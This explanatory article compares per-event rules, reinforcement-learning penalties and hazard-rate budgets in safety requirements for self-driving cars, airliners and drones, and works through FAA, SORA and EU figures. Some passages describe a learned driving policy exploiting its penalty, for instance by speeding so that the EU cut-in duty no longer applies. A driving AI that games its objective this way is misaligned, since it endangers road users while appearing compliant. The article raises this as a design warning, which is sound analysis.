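# Per-Incident Penalties and Hazard-Rate Budgets in Safety Requirements for Self-Driving Vehicles and Autonomous Aircraft

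## Three ways to write a safety requirement

A safety requirement for a self-driving vehicle or an autonomous aircraft sets a limit on dangerous behaviour. Regulators put these limits in approval rules, standards bodies put them in engineering standards, and developers put them in test plans and, where the machine learns its behaviour, in the training objective. Some requirements forbid an act outright, such as failing to stop for a pedestrian on a crossing. Others limit how often a bad event may happen, such as one death in ten million hours of driving. Training objectives commonly take a third form, subtracting a number from the learner's score each time the bad event occurs.

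A car that moves among people at a useful speed always has some chance of hitting one of them. Whoever writes the safety requirement must therefore decide which behaviour is wrong regardless of the outcome, or how much harm is tolerable, or how much weight to give a harm relative to getting passengers to their destination. A vehicle that meets one of these kinds of requirement may fail another.

The example for all three is a car with an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that do all of the driving without human supervision. The car drives in a city and sometimes encounters a pedestrian who is crossing the road or may be about to.

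### Rule, penalty and budget

A per-event requirement has the form "never do X". For the car, X might be entering a crossing while a pedestrian is on it. An assessor judges each encounter separately, and one breach is enough to fail. Myers and Saigol (2020), in *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, call such rules prescriptive. In their scheme, designed for the official approval of new vehicle models, a single breach in one simulated test fails the whole driving system.

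The difficulty with a rule of the form "never do X" is defining X. Myers and Saigol allow no collisions when every other road user behaves reasonably. When someone else behaves unreasonably, they let the car break a traffic rule to avoid a crash, much as prosecutors usually don't charge a human driver for doing so. The rule then has an exception, and someone has to define both the exception and the word "reasonably" precisely enough for a computer to check. A regulator could avoid this by requiring the car to do no worse than a reference driver model in every encounter. Myers and Saigol argue against this because the regulator would have to build and verify its own driving algorithm, and developers would have a strong reason to copy it.

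The penalty comes from reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error. At each moment the car's software takes in what the sensors show, chooses an action such as braking or holding its speed, and receives a number, the reward. The reward might be a point for every hundred metres of progress, less a small deduction for harsh braking. The rule that maps what the software observes to what it does is the policy. Training alters the policy, usually over a great many simulated trips, so that the total reward goes up. Since traffic is partly random, the same policy collects different totals on different trips, and the quantity to maximise is the average over all the trips that could happen. The notation for this average is E[R], the expected reward. (In the usual formal version, which *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) sets out, later rewards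 also weigh less than earlier ones.)

To make the car careful, the engineer subtracts a fixed amount λ for each incident. With N for the number of incidents, the objective is:

maximise E[R] − λE[N]

This formula does not forbid hitting anyone. Suppose that λ is 100 points and that, in some encounter, holding speed carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of striking the pedestrian. The expected penalty for holding speed is then 0.01 points. If braking would lose 0.05 points of progress, the best policy under this objective does not brake. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that an agent given −100 for a collision may still choose to collide if it expects more reward elsewhere. The penalty may also be on the wrong scale, or the software's learned estimate of future reward may be wrong in unfamiliar situations. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025)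 usefully describes λ as a price. The engineer sets the price of an incident, and the number of incidents under the resulting policy then depends on the value of everything else in the reward.

A budget fixes the quantity and leaves the price open. With T for operating time and β for the highest tolerable rate, it reads:

maximise E[R] subject to E[N]/T ≤ β

No amount of extra progress can make up for exceeding β. But the formula doesn't penalize incident rates below β, so it gives a policy no extra reward for running at half the permitted rate. Researchers call this kind of decision problem a constrained Markov decision process. It tracks reward and cost separately and holds the expected cost under a threshold. If the threshold applies to a trip of fixed length T, β is the threshold divided by T, ignoring the discount on later costs.

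Myers and Saigol call this second kind of test risk-based, and they point out that no single encounter can determine the result. Their tolerability statement covers the number of events of a given severity or worse per unit of time in use. Without the words "or worse", a car about to exceed its limit on events with thin safety margins could stay within that limit by having a collision instead.

### What goes into the count

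An incident is an event that causes harm or nearly does, such as a collision or a near mid-air collision between aircraft. A violation is a breach of a stated rule, whether or not harm follows. A car that drives over an occupied crossing but misses the pedestrian by a wide margin has committed a violation, but no incident has occurred. An incident can also occur without a violation, as when a pedestrian runs out from behind a van and a lawfully driven car cannot stop in time.

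The hazard rate is the expected number of incidents of a stated kind per hour, mile or flight hour, and a hazard-rate budget is a maximum for it. In ISO 26262, the international standard for malfunctions of electronic systems in road vehicles, a hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A camera that misses people in dark clothing would be a hazard in that sense, while the hazard rate counts the incidents that result. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) compares definitions across standards and shows that they also differ over which events matter. Harm in ISO 26262 means injury to people, while the term in UL 4600, an American standard written for autonomous vehicles, is "loss", which includes damage to property, animals and the environment. Crushing a parked bicycle would therefore count as a loss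 under UL 4600 but not as harm under ISO 26262.

Exposure is how often the system meets the situation in which an incident could happen. It ties the rate to the car's skill:

incidents per hour = encounters per hour × chance of an incident in each encounter

Suppose that a car has a 1 in 10 million chance of striking a pedestrian in any encounter. In a city centre with 20 encounters an hour, its hazard rate is 2 collisions per million hours. On a motorway where it encounters a pedestrian once in 100 hours, the same car has a rate of 1 per billion hours, which is 2,000 times lower. For a similar case, *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) expresses exposure as the mean time between pedestrians, with separate assumptions for urban and highway driving. A hazard rate therefore applies to a car in a particular operational design domain (ODD),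 which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the car is meant to operate.

People also use "exposure" more loosely for the hours or miles in the denominator of a rate. Hours and miles are the coarsest measure of exposure, but they are much better than none. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, explain why using American crash reports, which companies must file with the federal road-safety regulator. A company whose cars drive more miles, or in harder places, has more opportunities to file a report, so the number of reports alone does not show whose cars are riskier.

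### Expected deaths and actual deaths

The budget limits E[N], an average, and in any given year the actual number will differ from it. How far it differs is a matter of simple arithmetic if incidents arrive independently of one another and at a constant rate. The count then follows the Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly k events, when the expected number is m, is

P(k) = e^(−m) m^k / k!

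and the probability of no event at all is e^(−m).

A fleet of 3,000 vehicles, each driving 10 hours a day, covers 3,000 × 10 × 365, or about 11 million hours a year. If its hazard rate is exactly 10^-7 fatalities per hour, the indicative figure in the European Union's approval rule for driverless vehicles, the expected number of deaths is about 1.1 a year. The chance of a year without any deaths is e^(−1.1), or about 33%, so a fleet of this size that meets its budget still has a 67% chance of killing at least one person in a year. The chance of three or more deaths is roughly 10%.

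For comparison, Myers and Saigol estimate the United Kingdom's fatal crash rate at 1.7 × 10^-7 per hour driven, so human drivers covering the same 11 million hours would have about 1.9 fatal crashes. Under the same budget of 10^-7 per hour, a single car driven 10 hours a day would average about 2,700 years between deaths.

Conversely, a fleet that runs at twice its budget still has an 11% chance of a year with no deaths. So neither a death nor a year without deaths proves whether a fleet kept to its budget. A per-event rule avoids this problem, at least for the event itself, because an investigator who has the recording can find out whether the car entered an occupied crossing and needs no other data to call it a violation.

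Neither Poisson assumption is quite right for a fleet. One crash can kill several people, so *Software Safety Demonstration and Idemnification* (2015) uses a compound Poisson process, in which events arrive at random and each brings a random amount of loss. Every vehicle may also run the same software, so a faulty update can cause a cluster of crashes within days. For the same expected number of deaths, clustering means more years with no deaths and more years with many. The 67% figure is best read as applying when deaths occur one at a time and independently.

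### Two cars in opposite orders

A car that breaks more rules than another does not necessarily hit more people, so violations and incidents are not interchangeable measures. The following figures are invented long-run averages.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of driving | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Encounters at crossings | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Failures to give way (violations) | 2,000 | 100 |
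| Pedestrians struck (incidents) | 2 | 10 |
| Incidents per hour | 0.00002 | 0.0001 |
| Reward for progress, in points | 200,000 | 200,500 |

System A detects nearly all pedestrians but creeps across in front of them at walking pace. System B stops for every pedestrian it detects, but occasionally misses one and drives through at full speed. B commits one-twentieth as many violations as A but has five times as many incidents.

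Both systems fail the rule "always give way", and an inspector counting breaches would reject A first. Only A meets a budget of one pedestrian struck per 20,000 hours. Under a per-incident penalty, the system that scores higher depends on the size of the penalty and what it applies to. At 50 points per pedestrian struck, B scores higher (200,000 against 199,900), and at 100 points A does (199,800 against 199,500). If the engineer penalizes failures to give way instead, B scores higher whatever the size of the penalty.

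A system similar to System A has appeared in simulation. *TARGET* (2023) generated test scenarios from traffic rules, tested four driving systems on them, and recorded rule violations and collisions separately. One system, Auto, often broke rules that required it to give way, yet it seldom collided because the simulator gave it the true positions of surrounding objects. The other systems had to perceive those objects with neural networks.

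Koopman and Widen give a reason for a regulator to count violations as well as incidents. They imagine a car that rolls through stop signs whenever it judges the junction clear, and a study showing that this prevents enough rear-end collisions to improve safety overall. They expect that people would still consider the car an unreasonable risk, since its maker would have programmed it to break traffic law, and a pedestrian whom the car failed to detect would have a strong claim for negligence. The programming of one real driving system let it roll through stops at up to 5.6 miles per hour, and the American regulator treated this as a safety defect and had the system recalled.

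Waymo, the American robotaxi company, considers both aggregate outcomes and behaviour in single events. In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues at the company (2025) call the opposition between the two a false one. Of the twelve criteria that Waymo reviews before it deploys a new version, one compares predicted collisions per million miles, by severity, with a human benchmark. Another concerns the rules of the road, and part of it sets targets for violations per mile or for the success rate per encounter, which is something like a budget for rule-breaking. Looking at both is surely better than looking at one, but the two can still conflict, and somebody has to decide what to do with System A. Favarò and colleagues say that adding up all the risks into one number is not currently possible, so the decision depends on the reviewers' judgement.

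### Four questions for any requirement

Because the form of a requirement can reverse the verdict, there are four questions to ask about each one. The first is what it counts. "Pedestrian struck", "failure to give way" and "death" make three different requirements, even if the rest of the wording is the same.

A requirement that limits a rate has to specify the exposure it is measured over, because rates per hour, per mile and per encounter can change differently. For example, a company's figures may improve when it shifts its cars from city streets to motorways, even though the software hasn't changed.

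Lin and colleagues observe that the operator usually has the fullest record of miles and circumstances for checking a requirement, but also has an interest in the result. Favarò and colleagues publish Waymo's criteria without the numerical targets, so an outsider with only their paper can learn what the company measures but not what would count as failing. If a requirement is written as a penalty, there may be nothing to check. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that a stated limit is a true or false claim about the model, which others can test and contest, whereas an engineer can lower a penalty coefficient and call it tuning. They confine the argument to non-negotiable requirements and accept penalties for softer preferences such as, presumably, a smooth ride.

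Each kind of requirement still allows some harm. The rule about crossings does not cover collisions elsewhere. The penalty allows any incident whose benefit outweighs the penalty. A budget on total deaths allows a change in who dies. Koopman and Widen imagine automation that halves road deaths while doubling pedestrian deaths. For example, 100 deaths, including 20 pedestrians, might become 50 deaths, including 40 pedestrians. Separate budgets would prevent that shift, and *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) divides the total in a similar way, reserving part of the overall risk limit for each hazard that needs mitigation. But with finer divisions, each kind of event is rarer, so it takes more driving to find out whether the car is keeping within its limits.

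## Airliner systems and the one-in-a-billion failure rate

Airliner regulators have divided a safety budget into very small parts since the 1960s, when British officials wrote the standard for Concorde. They set a maximum probability per flight hour for every dangerous way an aircraft's systems can fail, and the maximum falls as the consequences get worse. The American rule is section 25.1309 of the airworthiness code for large aeroplanes (14 CFR part 25), which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) administers. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a matching paragraph, CS 25.1309. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a final rule, introduced the current American text and brought the two closer together, although a few differences remain.

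The rule applies to failure conditions, which are states that affect the aeroplane or the people in or near it and that one or more failures or errors helped cause. For example, "both pilots' displays show the wrong altitude" would be one failure condition, whether the cause is a blocked sensor or a broken wire. Manufacturers list these conditions early in the design, classify each by its worst credible effect, and then must show that it is rare enough.

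| Severity | Effect | Term in the rule | Guideline per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | Remote | 10^-5 or less |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, or serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote | 10^-7 or less |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | Extremely improbable | 10^-9 or less |

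The rule contains only the words in the third column. The numbers are in an advisory circular, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which describes one acceptable way to comply and has no legal force. In the circular, 10^-9 means "on the order of" 10^-9, and a calculated value can be up to three times higher because data on component failures are rarely precise.

In words, an extremely improbable condition is one that nobody expects to occur during the operating life of all aeroplanes of the type. The numerical limit of 10^-9 per flight hour can be less strict than this definition. If a manufacturer sells 2,000 aeroplanes and each flies 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, the fleet flies 150 million hours. A condition with a probability of exactly 10^-9 per hour then has an expected count of 0.15 and about a 14% chance of occurring at least once. The FAA warns that meeting the numerical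 limit is not enough if experience indicates that the condition can occur.

The circular also prevents manufacturers from making a risk look smaller by averaging it over a long flight. Some failures, such as a fault in the automatic landing system, matter only in one phase of flight. If such a fault had a probability of 5 × 10^-9 per landing, averaging it over a ten-hour flight would give 5 × 10^-10 per hour, which would appear to comply. The FAA instead tells manufacturers to divide the probability per flight by one hour, whatever the flight's length. The result is 5 × 10^-9 per hour, which is over the limit even with the factor of three.

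### Where the number comes from

The British Civil Aviation Authority started from the record of the time, which it put at about one severe accident per million flight hours. It roughly estimated that the aircraft's own systems caused 10% of these accidents, and it decided that systems on Concorde should do no worse:

10^-6 × 0.1 = 10^-7 severe accidents per flight hour from all systems together

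The Concorde standard set no number for an individual catastrophic failure condition, only this total. But a total is awkward to work with, because nobody can tell whether an aircraft meets it until every system has been analysed. When the authority carried the standard over into its general airworthiness requirements, it assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

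10^-7 / 100 = 10^-9 per flight hour for each condition

Of these three inputs, only the accident rate has much data behind it. The 10% was a rough estimate, and Sassofia (2024), an aviation training company, describes the hundred conditions as an arbitrary assumption. The circular limits each condition but sets no numerical cap on their sum, so an aeroplane with 300 catastrophic failure conditions, each at 10^-9, could have three times the total that the British authority had in mind.

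The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the values since. It states that they are not goals for the accident rate, and it defends them by arguing that aircraft in service have been acceptably safe. That safety record is reasonable support for the whole method but weaker support for 10^-9 in particular, because the same aircraft also had to follow the fail-safe design rules described below.

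### Dividing the limit in a fault tree

Flight testing cannot confirm a rate of 10^-9 before approval because it would take far too many flight hours, so manufacturers calculate the rate instead. The FAA noted in its 1988 guidance, which the 2024 circular replaced, that the rule called for analysis as the main way to show compliance.

The usual tool is a fault tree. The engineer puts the failure condition at the top and works down through the combinations of events that could cause it. The engineer adds the probabilities of two events if either is enough (as long as the probabilities are small), and multiplies them if both events are needed and they are independent. A minimal cut set is a set of events that is enough to cause the failure condition, but would not be enough if any event were removed. The combined probability of all the minimal cut sets must not exceed the limit.

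Take an invented aircraft whose elevators have two control computers, either of which can do the whole job. Losing both is catastrophic. Each computer fails at a rate of 10^-5 per hour, an average flight lasts 2.5 hours, and the crew confirms before every flight that both work. The probability that a given computer fails during the flight is 2.5 × 10^-5. For both it is

(2.5 × 10^-5)² = 6.25 × 10^-10 per flight, or 2.5 × 10^-10 per flight hour

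One computer alone would be 10,000 times over the limit, while the pair uses a quarter of it. The engineer can give the remaining 7.5 × 10^-10 to other causes of the same failure condition, such as the loss of both power supplies or both hydraulic systems. If the hydraulics fail more often than planned, the engineer has to offset the excess elsewhere in the tree or add a third channel.

The multiplication is valid only if the computers fail independently. Suppose 1% of each computer's failures come from overheating in the bay they share, and that overheating always disables both. Overheating would then disable both computers at a rate of 10^-7 per hour, 100 times the limit for the whole failure condition. Making the computers more reliable in other respects would hardly help. Even if the hydraulics and power supplies never failed, shared causes would have to account for less than one in 10,000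 of each computer's failures to meet the limit.

Engineers therefore spend much of their effort looking for reasons the multiplication might be wrong. The circular names leaking fluids, local fires, a sensor that feeds several systems, and errors in design, manufacture or maintenance. Engineers check each zone of the aeroplane for equipment that could damage its neighbours, and separately trace what a burst tyre or a bird strike could disable at the same time. If they cannot show that two failures are independent, the FAA counts them as one.

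An aircraft with a hidden fault may fly for weeks with only one working channel. The 2024 rule has a separate requirement for catastrophic conditions that result from just two failures, one of which can remain undetected for more than one flight. The manufacturer must first show that adding more fault tolerance is impractical. The total probability of the hidden failures that could combine with a given second failure must then not exceed 1/1000, and once a hidden failure has occurred, the remaining probability of catastrophe must not exceed about 10^-5 per hour.

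An example in the circular shows that this requirement is stricter than the overall rate. A hidden fault arises at 4 × 10^-6 per hour, and maintenance staff check for it every 1,000 hours, so its probability is 4 × 10^-3. The second failure has a probability of 2.5 × 10^-7 in a flight of 2.5 hours. The product is 10^-9 per flight, or 4 × 10^-10 per hour, which is within the catastrophic limit. The design still fails because the hidden fault's probability is more than 1/1000. The average risk is small, but too many flights would take off with the hidden fault present, when one more failure would be catastrophic.

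### No single failure may be catastrophic

Section 25.1309 also requires that no single failure result in a catastrophic failure condition. Designers following the circular assume that any one component or connection can fail on any flight, regardless of its probability, and make sure that the aeroplane survives.

Suppose a single bolt holds the linkage between the controls and the elevator, and an engineer calculates its failure rate as 10^-12 per hour. That rate is 1,000 times lower than the limit for catastrophic failures, but the FAA would still reject the design. Two bolts that each fail at 10^-6 per hour might pass, if either can carry the load and nothing is likely to break both. The ban on catastrophic single failures is a "never" rule that applies to the design rather than to each encounter in traffic.

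The single-failure rule is older than the numerical limits on failure rates. It protects against errors in failure-rate estimates, because nobody has observed enough bolts for long enough to know that one fails at 10^-12 per hour. It would be hard to get the same protection by lowering the limit, because an overconfident engineer who can claim 10^-12 can probably claim 10^-14 too.

The rule has exceptions. A manufacturer does not have to assume a failure if any knowledgeable, experienced person would unequivocally conclude that it would not happen, and the circular forbids using probabilities to make that case. The FAA may also accept a single failure that is catastrophic only in combination with extremely remote weather or operating conditions. Section 25.1309(b) excludes engine rotors that burst through their casing and debris from broken propellers because other rules cover them.

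The treatment of pilots leaves a larger gap in the analysis. The FAA does not consider it feasible to assign probabilities to crew errors. The analysis may assume that the crew takes the required action correctly if the warning is recognisable and the action does not overload them. The manufacturer has to check these assumptions with pilots and human-factors specialists, in a simulator where necessary. Even so, a fault tree that relies on the crew can give a figure of 10^-9 without including the chance that they misread the warning or react too late.

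### Software and learned components

Software has no failure rate in these calculations either. Records from thousands of hydraulic pumps show how often they wear out, but software doesn't wear out. A mistake in software is present in every copy from the first day and has an effect whenever the inputs that trigger it occur. The FAA therefore distinguishes errors, such as mistakes in requirements or code, from the failures they may cause.

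A complex system has too many internal states to test every case, so the FAA accepts development assurance instead, which is planned and systematic work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation. This work must be more rigorous where a malfunction could have worse effects. For software, the circular refers to DO-178, a five-level standard from the American organisation RTCA. Level A applies where an error could contribute to a catastrophic failure condition, and level E where it would have no effect on safety. The current edition, DO-178C, has 71 objectives at level A and 26 at level D.

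A level describes the work done to develop the software, and there is no accepted way to convert it into a number for the fault tree. If the two elevator computers run the same program, an error in it could stop both at once, and the 2.5 × 10^-10 calculated from hardware failures would not include that event. A designer can reduce this risk by giving the second computer different software or by adding a simple backup. But two teams working from the same faulty requirement may make the same mistake, so independence between programs is much harder to argue for than independence between pumps.

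Developers of conventional software trace each piece of code to a written requirement. For a learned component, such as a neural network that finds the runway in a camera image, it is unclear what they should check against. The code that runs the network is short and easy to trace, but the network's behaviour depends on millions of numbers fitted to training data, and no written requirement states which patterns of pixels are a runway.

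The network can also give a wrong answer when every part of it works as designed. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) describes the car industry's separate standards for these problems. ISO 26262 is limited to malfunctions, while ISO 21448 covers risks from the specification itself. A network that misses a runway in low sun while its computer is working is closer to the problems ISO 21448 covers.

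A network's errors can be counted in tests, but treating them like pump failures in a fault tree can understate the risk. Suppose a network misses the runway on 1 approach in 10,000, and a second network, trained separately, does the same. If their errors were independent, both would miss it on 1 approach in 100 million, or 10^-8, which is still ten times the catastrophic limit. If the second network fails on one in ten of the images that the first gets wrong, the joint rate rises to 10^-5. Two networks trained on similar images are quite likely to fail on the same ones. The error rates also apply only to conditions like those in the test, so a new airport or a different camera could change them.

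EASA has proposed to deal with this through "learning assurance", which extends development assurance to the training data, the training process and checks on the trained model. Its March 2024 concept paper gives guidance for systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and leaves reinforcement learning for a later issue. In November 2025 the agency opened a consultation on NPA 2025-07, a first regulatory proposal for trustworthy AI that builds on this guidance. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE formed a joint group in 2019 to write ARP6983/ED-324, a process standard for machine learning in aviation. The standard was still a draft in early 2025, and the group had limited the first edition to models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. A policy trained by trial and error to avoid penalties would fall outside both that edition and the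 2024 guidance.

A developer also could not simply copy the catastrophic limit into the training objective. A policy running at exactly 10^-9 per hour would have an expected 0.001 catastrophes in a million hours of simulated flight, so a penalty on catastrophes would almost never apply unless the simulator made dangerous situations much more common than they are in real flight. The developer could instead penalise a more frequent event, such as a near miss, as the designers of the collision-avoidance system ACAS X did when they set a penalty for each event, but would then need separate evidence about how near misses relate to catastrophes.

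The single-failure rule is easier to apply to a learned component, because the designer can assume that the component gives the worst possible output and show that something else on the aeroplane prevents the catastrophe. A conventional monitor might do this by rejecting the network's output and handing over to a simpler system. But the monitor has to recognise the bad output, which is difficult if the only evidence of the runway's position is the image that the network has misread.

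### Drones and the people below them

For most drones, the main risk to life is to people who are not on board. The Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), developed by JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, therefore starts from a target for people on the ground. In edition 2.5, from 2024, the target is no more than one death per million flight hours, or 10^-6 per hour. It covers the whole operation, so a crash caused by pilot error counts as much as one caused by motor failure.

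The reasoning behind it, in simplified form, is:

deaths per hour = losses of control per hour × people in the area that a crash would hit

Suppose a falling drone would kill anyone within an area of 10 square metres. Over a town with 5,000 people per square kilometre outdoors, that area contains 0.05 people on average, so the operator may lose control no more than 2 × 10^-5 times per hour, or once in 50,000 hours. Over farmland with 5 people per square kilometre, once in 50 hours would meet the same target. Operators don't normally do this calculation. SORA classifies an operation by the drone's size and speed and the number of people below, and requires more rigorous evidence about design, training and procedures as the risk increases.

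The SORA target of 10^-6 covers deaths from all causes, while the airliner figure of 10^-9 covers one failure condition, so the target is not simply 1,000 times laxer. If an airliner had a hundred catastrophic conditions, each at the limit, and each occurrence killed 100 people, it would cause 10^-5 deaths per hour, ten times the SORA target. Most of the dead would be passengers, who chose to fly, whereas the people under a drone usually get no benefit from the flight.

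In mid-2026, most commercial drone flights beyond the pilot's visual line of sight in the United States still required an individual waiver. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* describes the FAA's proposed Part 108 as a separate route for making such flights routine. The August 2025 proposal covers low-altitude operations and excludes carrying people, and the law firm DLA Piper (2025) describes it as performance-based. The FAA reopened the proposal for comment from 28 January to 11 February 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *FAA Invites Fresh Input on Expansive Drone Rule*, 2026).

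The FAA missed the 1 February 2026 deadline that a presidential order had set for the final Part 108 rule. It sent the rule to the White House's regulatory review office on 10 July, according to *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026), and had not yet published the text when the review began. The drone news site DroneXL (2026) attributes much of the delay to a dispute over right of way. The proposal would change which aircraft has to yield when a drone and a crewed aircraft meet at low altitude. A target for deaths per hour cannot settle that dispute, because two aircraft approaching each other need a rule that both can follow at that moment.

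## The EU approval rule for driverless vehicles

In the European Union, national authorities must approve a new vehicle model under common EU rules before the manufacturer can sell it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) contains the rules for the automated driving systems of vehicles that need no human driver. It covers three uses: carrying passengers or goods within a predefined area, as a robotaxi does; driving a fixed route, such as a lorry's route between two depots; and automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself.

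The regulation sets a standard for the vehicle's overall risk, which the manufacturer may express as deaths per hour, and also requires the vehicle to avoid collisions in particular encounters. Annex II contains the overall standard, along with other performance requirements. Annex III, which governs how an authority checks compliance, contains the rules for particular encounters.

### How binding the figure of 10^-7 is

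Paragraph 7 of Annex II requires the manufacturer to ensure that the vehicle is free of "unreasonable safety risks". The regulation defines an unreasonable risk as an overall risk to occupants and other road users that is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The manufacturer must set its own acceptance criteria for the remaining risk, taking into account accident data, the performance of competent and careful drivers, and the state of the technology, where this information is available.

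The figure of 10^-7 deaths per hour of operation appears only in a footnote to this paragraph. It is based on EU accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars, and the footnote presents it as an indicative total that a manufacturer "could" consider. The footnote also allows other metrics and methods if the manufacturer can show that they lead to an absence of unreasonable risk.

The footnote's figure is therefore a suggestion. The law requires the manufacturer to choose criteria, justify them and show that the vehicle does not increase risk. But the manufacturer may choose a different number, count injuries or collisions instead of deaths, or measure per kilometre instead of per hour. A vehicle could also meet the figure and still fail the binding test by increasing risk. If human-driven buses on the same routes killed one person in 50 million hours, or 2 × 10^-8 per hour, a driverless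 bus at 10^-7 would be five times as dangerous as the service it replaced.

*Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024) calls the footnote "merely one example" of how to use accident data. The Commission's Joint Research Centre published this voluntary guidance to help manufacturers and authorities apply the regulation consistently. It suggests comparing a robotaxi with a taxi and a driverless shuttle with a bus, because an average for the whole transport system does not reflect any particular vehicle or place. Without good enough data on a comparable service, the manufacturer can propose criteria based on expert judgement.

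The unit of a safety limit affects how strict it is, because a limit per hour allows slower vehicles more deaths per kilometre. At 10^-7 deaths per hour, a robotaxi averaging 20 km/h would cause 5 deaths per billion kilometres and a lorry averaging 80 km/h would cause 1.25, a fourfold difference.

Accident data also cover all drivers, including drunk and reckless ones, whereas the regulation refers to competent and careful driving. Suppose dangerous drivers account for 5% of driving hours and 40% of deaths. If the average rate is 10^-7 deaths per hour, the rate for everyone else is 10^-7 × 0.60/0.95, or about 6.3 × 10^-8. Ciuffo and colleagues warn that the drivers in fatal crashes are not representative of careful drivers, and suggest that a manufacturer could compensate by setting a more ambitious target.

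### When another vehicle cuts in

Annex III lists encounters in which the vehicle must avoid a collision. For example, it must not hit a vehicle ahead that brakes as hard as it can, unless another vehicle has cut in. When a vehicle does cut in, there may be too little room to stop, so the regulation limits the duty with a formula. The driverless vehicle must avoid the collision if

time to collision > v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

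The time to collision is the gap between the two vehicles divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. It applies from the moment when the other vehicle is more than 30 cm into the lane. The symbols on the right are:

- v, the relative speed, which is how much faster the driverless vehicle is going than the one cutting in
- β, the maximum deceleration of the driverless vehicle, which is 6 m/s² for most vehicles
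- ρ, the time it needs to start emergency braking, which is 0.1 seconds
- τ, the time it then needs to reach full braking, which is 0.3 seconds for most vehicles

The formula follows from the distance needed to brake. The vehicle closes the gap at speed v for ρ seconds before it starts to brake. Its deceleration then builds up over τ seconds, which adds about as much distance as a further delay of τ/2. Braking at β until the relative speed is zero adds v²/(2β). Adding the three distances and dividing by v gives the time in the formula.

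At a relative speed of 60 km/h, or 16.67 m/s, the threshold is

16.67/(2 × 6) + 0.1 + 0.3/2 = 1.39 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 1.64 seconds

This matches the value in the regulation's table and corresponds to a gap of about 27 metres. If the other vehicle cuts in 28 metres ahead, the time to collision is 1.68 seconds, and even one collision breaches the rule, however rare such collisions are. At 27 metres the time is 1.62 seconds, and the formula does not require the driverless vehicle to avoid the collision. The duty also lapses if the other vehicle was visible for less than 0.72 seconds before it cut in. Below the threshold, the system may switch from avoiding the collision to reducing its severity only if the manufacturer can demonstrate that this is safer, for example because braking is better than swerving.

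Vehicles with standing or unbelted passengers have more lenient thresholds, presumably because hard braking could throw them to the floor. When another vehicle cuts in, the regulation assumes that these vehicles brake at only 2.4 m/s² and uses a τ of 0.12 seconds.

| Relative speed | Threshold, all passengers belted | Gap | Threshold, standing or unbelted passengers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 0.71 s | 4 m | 1.32 s | 7 m |
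| 40 km/h | 1.18 s | 13 m | 2.47 s | 27 m |
| 60 km/h | 1.64 s | 27 m | 3.63 s | 61 m |

Suppose a car cuts in 50 metres ahead of a driverless bus at a relative speed of 60 km/h. The bus has to avoid the collision if everyone on board is wearing a seat belt, but not if some passengers are standing. If a cyclist cuts in instead, the assumed deceleration is 6 m/s² even with standing passengers, and the threshold falls to 1.55 seconds, or a gap of 26 metres. In effect, the regulation requires the bus to risk passengers falling to protect a cyclist, but not to protect people in another car. An engineer who trained the bus with penalties would have to express the same judgement through the relative sizes of the penalties for falls and collisions.

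A developer could build the cut-in rule into a training simulator, which can measure every term, and penalise only the collisions that the vehicle has a duty to avoid. But the vehicle's own speed affects whether the duty applies. If a car cuts in 27 metres ahead at a relative speed of 50 km/h, the time to collision is 1.94 seconds and the threshold is 1.41 seconds, so the vehicle must avoid a collision. If the vehicle had been going 10 km/h faster, the time to collision would have been 1.62 seconds and the threshold 1.64 seconds, and a collision would have carried no penalty. A policy trained with this penalty alone could learn to avoid the penalty by driving faster. Annex II also requires the vehicle to drive at safe speeds and anticipate cut-ins, but those duties are much harder to quantify.

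The thresholds apply in all environmental conditions, although a vehicle on a wet road may not be able to brake at 6 m/s². At a relative speed of 60 km/h, lowering β to 4 m/s² raises the threshold from 1.64 to 2.33 seconds. Between those two values, the vehicle would be required to avoid a collision that it could not avoid by braking alone. Driving more slowly would reduce this gap but not eliminate it, because the formula still assumes 6 m/s². The manufacturer would have to make the vehicle react before the other car is in its lane, have it steer around the car, or exclude slippery roads from its operational design domain.

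### Pedestrians, cyclists and harmless objects

On urban and rural roads, a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in front of it at up to 5 km/h, or a cyclist who crosses at up to 15 km/h, if nothing blocks the view. This duty applies whatever manoeuvre the vehicle is making. It does not cover a child who runs across the road, because 5 km/h is walking pace. If the vehicle can no longer avoid the child, the manufacturer again has to justify any switch from avoiding the collision to reducing its severity.

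When a pedestrian or cyclist emerges from behind an obstruction, the vehicle only has to slow by at least 20 km/h before impact. A vehicle travelling at 50 km/h that hit the pedestrian at 30 km/h would comply with this rule. Annex II separately requires the vehicle to anticipate pedestrians who may be hidden, presumably by slowing down beside parked vans, for example.

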